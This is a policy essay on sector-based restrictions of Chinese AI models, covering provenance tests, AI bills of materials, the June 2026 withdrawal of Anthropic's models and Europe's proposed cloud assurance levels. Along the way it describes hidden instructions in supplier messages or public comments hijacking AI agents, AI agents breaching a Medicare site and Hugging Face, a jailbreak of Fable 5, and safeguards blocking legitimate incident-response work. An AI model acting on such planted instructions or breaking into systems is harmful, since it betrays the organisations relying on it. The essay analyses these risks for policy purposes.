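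The second test in the last scenario helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. If a chatbot that doesn't use R1 resembles it because both were trained on similar data, another comparison of answers may well flag it again. Comparing the weights would be a better check.

In the first scenario, a government that removed every flagged product would punish about 48 innocent suppliers. It would do better to use the flags to decide which suppliers to question. A clean result is more reliable, because only 2 or 3 of the roughly 905 unflagged products would contain a covered model, but this applies only to the kinds of copying the test can detect.

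Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a tool for detecting derived models can make. Their tool therefore reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent" with derivation from another, and shows the scores of unrelated pairs of models for comparison.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, so that when someone finds a flaw in one component, customers can check whether they are affected. An AI bill of materials would add the parent model and its version, who modified it, what data they used and where the model runs. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software bills of materials, already have fields for AI models.

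Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that the House committees recommended an AI bill of materials and a standard for recording where models come from. Either would give an agency more information than it could get by searching what the supplier happens to hold.

The list would still depend on suppliers knowing what they bought. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, has an optional field for a model's parent, but nobody verifies it. More than 60 per cent of the models there state no parent, according to earlier research that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. A firm that fine-tuned one of these could fill in its list honestly and still not know that the model came from DeepSeek.

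Lists also go out of date when a supplier changes the model behind a hosted product, so the buyer would have to require a new list after every change.

Provenance tests work better when the supplier has listed the models in its product. Nikolić and colleagues found that almost all their matches were correct when they tested one named parent model instead of searching among many. An agency could test a sample of its products against the suppliers' lists, and ask for weights or training records where the results disagreed with a list. A supplier that had knowingly given a false list could then face a claim for fraud or breach of contract, which is much easier to prove than a model's ancestry from statistics alone.

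If a product's model was distilled from a banned one, the supplier's own record of its training data may be the only usable evidence. A bill-of-materials requirement could make suppliers name any model whose outputs they trained on, as Nvidia did voluntarily. Agencies would then need to know whether the rules forbid such a product, and the US order on DeepSeek leaves that unclear.

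## Is restriction by sector workable for frontier AI?

Restriction by sector works fairly well against a chatbot app, because a government can see the app and control the phones it is on. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is harder to keep out of one sector because the same model can write a power company's software, answer a hotel's customers and act as an agent on other people's websites. The leading models are also American, so a country that bans Chinese tools may come to depend on models that the US government can withdraw, as it did for almost three weeks in June 2026.

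### The case for sector rules

A foreign intelligence service would learn far more from a defence ministry's chats with DeepSeek than from a bakery's. A sector rule applies to the ministry but not the bakery. The ministry can also comply more easily, because it already has staff who control its phones, filter its network and vet its suppliers.

Private companies can save a lot of money with the models that ministries stop using. Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up that sells AI assistants for email and scheduling, was spending more on Anthropic's models by mid-2026 than on the salaries of more than two dozen employees. It cut the cost of running its AI to a tenth by moving to DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model, according to Li's (2026) *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology*. Li writes for a Chinese state magazine, but the figures come from the founder's interview with the American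 broadcaster NPR. The federal DeepSeek order does not affect this saving unless Lindy works for a federal agency, whereas a general ban would have ended it.

A general ban would also be hard to enforce. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Daniel Remler, a senior fellow at the think tank CNAS, notes that a ban cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Criminals would keep their copies after law-abiding companies deleted theirs. An agency enforcing a ban on its own systems can at least search its computers for copies.

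Sector rules are easy to adjust too. Australia can add a product to its deny list without passing a law, and Taiwan's ministries can set a strict rule for electricity companies and a mild one for insurers. A government that wanted to allow offline copies of a Chinese model could test them in a few offices first.

### Models cross the lines between sectors

Remler supports restrictions, but he thinks the line between critical and ordinary commercial uses is unstable, because a defence contractor may later use code that a start-up writes today. He notes that two widely used coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf, have incorporated models from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai).

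Suppose a water company buys scheduling software from a firm whose programmers used a Chinese AI model to write part of it. The model doesn't run on the water company's computers, and most current rules would not cover this case. The US contract clause, for example, covers what a supplier delivers or uses in its work on a federal contract, and the firm may have written the software before it had any such contract.

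AI agents create another route around sector restrictions. A hospital under a strict national rule might buy bandages from a wholesaler whose ordering agent runs on Moonshot's Kimi. That agent logs in to the hospital's supplier portal and writes to its purchasing department, where an American agent reads the messages. A hostile instruction hidden in a message could reach the hospital even though nobody there uses a Chinese tool. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics site also came from outside, where no purchasing rule applied to it.

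A sector restriction can be worth having even if it has gaps. The best-supported worry about DeepSeek is that officials' text ends up on servers in China, and banning the hosted service in ministries prevents most of that, regardless of who wrote the ministry's software. Code is also easier to check than a running model, because a buyer can scan it and it does not change by itself after delivery. Buyers should scan code anyway, because R1 sometimes wrote vulnerable code even without political trigger words.

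This reply works less well for agents. The hospital can't reliably tell which model its wholesaler uses, because tests of a model's origin require access to the model or a great many of its answers. It could instead give every outside agent a separate account with few permissions, and stop its own agent from acting on instructions in suppliers' messages. Both precautions would work equally well against a hijacked American agent.

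### Serious incidents with American models

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI said its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work, so it switched to a Chinese model from Z.ai.

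A rule based on country of origin would have allowed the models that caused the breach and banned the one that helped with the response. A Texas state agency in the same position would have needed its director's approval to use the Z.ai model, because Z.ai is on the state's list. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* uses the incident to argue for safety tests that apply to every capable model. It calls the idea that only Chinese open models are too risky "a smokescreen for protectionism".

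Supporters of origin rules can reply that their concern is who can give a model's developer orders, not how well the model behaves. When the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024, it decided that Russian law made the program's access to users' computers too dangerous, however well the program worked. Testing the current version could not have ruled out the danger, because Kaspersky could always send out a different one.

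That argument applies to DeepSeek's hosted service, which the company can change at any time. It is weaker for a downloaded copy of a Z.ai model, because Z.ai cannot update it. The remaining risk is that Z.ai planted something in the weights before release.

Remler adds that Chinese models also do badly in tests. In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every hacking and scam request, whereas comparable American models refused almost all of them. He concludes that no Chinese model would come close to passing a proper safety standard. This seems too strong, because Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did fairly well in CAISI's hijacking tests, although its results on misuse were mixed. Restricting models by country also does nothing about accidents with American agents, which could do more damage as the agents become more capable.

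### Pressure on private companies

The Trump administration considered restricting private use of Chinese models in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials discussed four measures:

- adding several Chinese AI developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which Axios' source said would effectively cut off US access to their models without a licence
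- publishing a security advisory that would discourage companies from using Chinese models
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using the department's supply chain powers against Chinese open-source models

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. The third came closest to a compromise, but cautious companies would probably have treated it as a ban, because no host can honestly guarantee that a model has no hidden behaviour.

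The pressure returned in 2026. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable American models. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubted it because Fable 5 had come out too late to have much effect on K3.

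By November the administration was considering a milder measure. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. It was unclear whether the plan would become a formal rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed the idea. Remler had argued in August that such labels would mean little unless the government also published test results for the models.

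These measures support the objection that sector rules spread beyond their sectors. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the government was relying on procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure on companies, an approach the person called "slower and more durable" than a ban. A rule for civil servants' computers can become part of a campaign to change what hotels and delivery companies buy. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expected the federal order to influence private companies' choices.

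The available figures do not show American companies generally abandoning Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many models, Chinese models have received more than 30 per cent of American companies' tokens every week since 8 February 2026, and up to 46 per cent, according to CNBC figures quoted in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026). AsiaOne reported that the site's three most popular models in October, the month DHS published its order, were all Chinese. But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so its figures probably overstate how much American business uses Chinese models. They also exclude use under direct contracts, such as a bank's contract with OpenAI.

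Companies under direct scrutiny have been more cautious, as Anysphere's talk of phasing out Chinese models suggests. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". Thomson Reuters, the news agency's owner, still uses Alibaba's Qwen, but says it has substantially retrained the model and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure.

### What a narrow rule costs

A company that works for both government and private customers can obey a sector rule by running two models, but it then has to keep them apart. Let *D* be what the company saves each year by using a Chinese model for everything, *s* the share of its AI work that the rule covers, and *F* the yearly cost of keeping the two systems separate. Running both costs *sD* + *F* more than using the Chinese model alone, while giving up the Chinese model completely costs *D*. Running both is therefore cheaper only if

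*F* < (1 − *s*)*D*

Suppose a company would pay $1 million a year for an American model or, at Lindy's ratio, $100,000 for a Chinese one. If 5 per cent of its AI work is for the government, using the Chinese model for the rest would save $855,000 a year, so running both models is worthwhile if separating them costs less than that. A small firm with a twentieth of that AI bill would save only $42,750, which might not pay for one engineer. Small firms are therefore more likely to drop either the Chinese model or their government customers.

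The federal order currently costs less than this because it names only DeepSeek, so a contractor could use Qwen for federal work. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told China's state-run Global Times that the order would substantially raise AI costs for US agencies and their contractors, but they can still use other cheap open-weight models, including Nvidia's Nemotron from the United States. Ma's prediction that the order would do little to limit the spread of Chinese models elsewhere is more convincing.

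China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and said it ignored the consensus between the two countries' leaders. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected more broadly to the disclosure plan, saying that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances". These complaints are less persuasive because China requires its own approval for public chatbots.

Restricted buyers mostly lose access to low prices rather than to the most capable models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American testers found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking tasks than other frontier models. An agency that wanted the strongest available model to find flaws in its software would therefore choose an American one anyway. An office that needs a capable model on its own servers loses more, because powerful American open alternatives were "limited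 at best", as Axios put it in July.

In July, 179 American technology founders and companies asked the White House to preserve access to open-weight models, including foreign ones. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic, which did not sign, opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models but wants action against distillation by companies in authoritarian states. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Both camps have money at stake, since many signatories use cheap open models and Anthropic sells an expensive alternative.

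Supporters of sector rules can answer that wider pressure is a separate decision, and that a government can prevent needless caution by clearly defining what its rule covers. DHS has made this harder by leaving "DeepSeek implementations" undefined. But some analysts want the rules to have wider effects. CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Communist Party leverage over other countries, even if nobody in Beijing acts.

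That leverage is limited for a model people have already downloaded, but it could grow with the next version or a stricter licence. Kimi K3's licence requires a company that rents out the model as a service to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. A ban in ministries would do little to reduce that leverage, so dependence is a stronger reason to fund alternatives than to adopt sector rules.

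### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

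The government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could turn the model into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow technique, which found minor flaws that other public models could also find.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Rozenshtein identified the probable legal basis as a type of letter that lets the Commerce Department require an export licence immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of AI chips to China. Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible but noted that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. He called on Congress to set proper standards and a defined process.

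On 26 June the US government allowed a group of trusted American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, then lost that access within days.

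None of the rules against Chinese AI would have protected an Italian or South Korean user of Fable 5. Such rules can even increase the danger, because a ministry that removes Chinese models has fewer alternatives when an American one becomes unavailable. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026) that the episode damaged the administration's own plan to export American AI. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported that companies were becoming more interested in open-source alternatives. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China may have the same worry about foreign suppliers.

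A defender of sector rules could reply that the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, affected two models and came from an ally. A clerk who loses Fable 5 can use an older model, but a ministry cannot recover secrets it has sent to a foreign government. That reply is good for offices that mainly handle text, but weaker for a power company that uses an agent to diagnose faults, because the company needs the agent most during an emergency. It should keep a tested replacement from another supplier, preferably one under a different government.

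### Europe's four levels

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the letter to Anthropic, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. It would classify cloud services for the public sector into four assurance levels. Every provider would need level 1, with very narrow exceptions. National governments and EU institutions would use risk assessments to decide when a service in a sector such as energy, health care or defence needed a higher level. Inside Global Tech (2026) describes the main conditions.

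| Level | Main conditions | Could a foreign-controlled provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unfixed flaws to a foreign government | Yes, though a Chinese one would struggle |
| 2 | Staff also in the EU; protection against foreign access to data, sanctions and trade controls | Possibly, but with difficulty |
| 3 | EU ownership and control | Only from a country that the Commission recognises |
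| 4 | Strongest certification; no foreign control over the software's development | No |

The level 1 condition on reporting flaws names no country, but a Chinese provider would find it hard to meet because of China's own reporting rules. Level 2 addresses the kind of order that Anthropic received in June. The Commission could recognise a country for level 3 only if it found that the country's government cannot force cloud providers to disrupt their service. It would be difficult to conclude this about the United States after the June letter.

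The most critical tier, which includes defence, might affect only a small part of public buying, roughly 1 per cent according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. In ordinary tenders for cloud and AI services, public buyers would also have to consider how much a bid contributes to Europe's technology industry. The proposal's explanatory text suggests giving this at most 15 of 120 points, so a clearly better American bid could still win.

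The proposal improves on a list of Chinese companies because it also covers interruptions by allies. But it may leave the most sensitive offices with weaker or more expensive tools, since European-controlled providers' share of the cloud market fell from about 29 per cent in 2017 to around 15 per cent in 2022. National risk assessments could also differ, so a hospital in Austria might need a higher level than one in Italy. It is unclear how level 4 would treat a European company that runs Alibaba's published model, since Alibaba designed the model but does not control the company's copy. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text.

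### The alternatives and the Federal Register's search tool

In September 2026 the US Federal Register's website, run by the National Archives, let visitors search public comments on proposed regulations with a tool built on Alibaba's Qwen. AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026) noted that the FBI had accused Alibaba of maliciously copying Anthropic's technology. The tool went offline on 16 September, at about the time people began posting about it on social media, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *外媒：美政府网站被发现使用中国AI模型提供搜索* (2026).

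AI experts thought the Federal Register website's Qwen tool might pose no security risk because the comments were public. Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF still saw a clear contradiction between the tool and Washington's competition with China over AI, according to 凤凰网's *美国《联邦公报》网站被曝使用阿里巴巴Qwen AI模型，上线后迅速下线* (2026). The table shows how the DeepSeek order, a broader ban and five alternatives would apply to this case.

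| Approach | Probable effect on the Qwen search tool |
|---|---|
| The federal DeepSeek order | None, because it names only DeepSeek |
| A government ban on all Chinese developers | Stops it, if the ban also covers adapted copies |
| Safety standards blind to origin | Allow it, if that version of Qwen passes |
| An approved list | Stops it until an official approves Qwen |
| Rules by data class | Allow it, because the comments are public |
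| Local hosting of open weights | Allows it on the agency's own servers |
| Government testing before release | None, if participation is voluntary and Alibaba stays out |

Standards that apply regardless of a tool's country of origin would focus on its actual weakness, which is its vulnerability to hijacking. Anyone may comment on a proposed regulation, so a lobbyist could submit a comment with hidden instructions that make the tool rank opposing comments lower. An American model that is easily hijacked would have the same weakness. Testers can check an open-weight model without its developer's help, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's.

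Remler wants NIST to write testing standards for both American and foreign models. Companies would adopt them voluntarily, and government contracts would later require them. But he would also test for ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, and an American model with an American slant would pass that test. *Regulate, Don't Ban* instead proposes tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control, and would require all capable models to pass before companies could sell them in the United States. That requirement would extend well beyond the public sector, and a tool for searching regulations would hardly need most of those tests.

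An approved list would have required an official at the National Archives to decide on the tool before the public found it. Louisiana already requires state approval for AI tools, including American ones. But small offices may wait months for an answer, and politics can influence who gets access. Tech Policy Press reported that in late June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Every organisation in that first group was American, so allies' cyber defenders had to wait.

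Data classes suit this case well because the agency would not have to argue over a tool that handles only public text. They would not prevent slanted results, so a visitor looking for comments on imports from Xinjiang might get a skewed selection, although the original comments would still be available.

Local hosting would keep visitors' searches away from Alibaba. It is also the only alternative here that would have protected a user from the June withdrawal, because nobody can withdraw a local copy. But the hardware for a frontier model is far beyond a town library's budget. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at one byte each the weights take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. Smaller models are cheaper to host, but local hosting does not prevent biased answers or hijacking.

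Pre-release testing is the weakest of these for open models from abroad. The US framework is voluntary and by its own terms does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Pre-release testing can also put American companies at a disadvantage. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result de facto licensing of the most powerful American models. R Street, a free-market think tank, objected that the June directive was mandatory preclearance with even less process than the voluntary framework.

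Testing before release can miss problems too. Anthropic said that government, British and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the dispute over a jailbreak still began soon afterwards. *Regulate, Don't Ban* therefore recommends continuing to test models and withdrawing those that fail. Withdrawal would work for Fable 5, which Anthropic runs on servers it controls, but not for Kimi K3, because anyone may already have a copy.

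Most governments cannot test frontier models themselves, so standards that ignore a model's origin would leave many of them relying on American and British results. Remler proposes regular joint assessments with allies, including Taiwan and the Netherlands. He estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing programme at CAISI. How quickly results are published also depends on political will. Remler, who was then working on AI diplomacy at the State Department, saw CAISI test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. In July 2026 the British and American testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released it.
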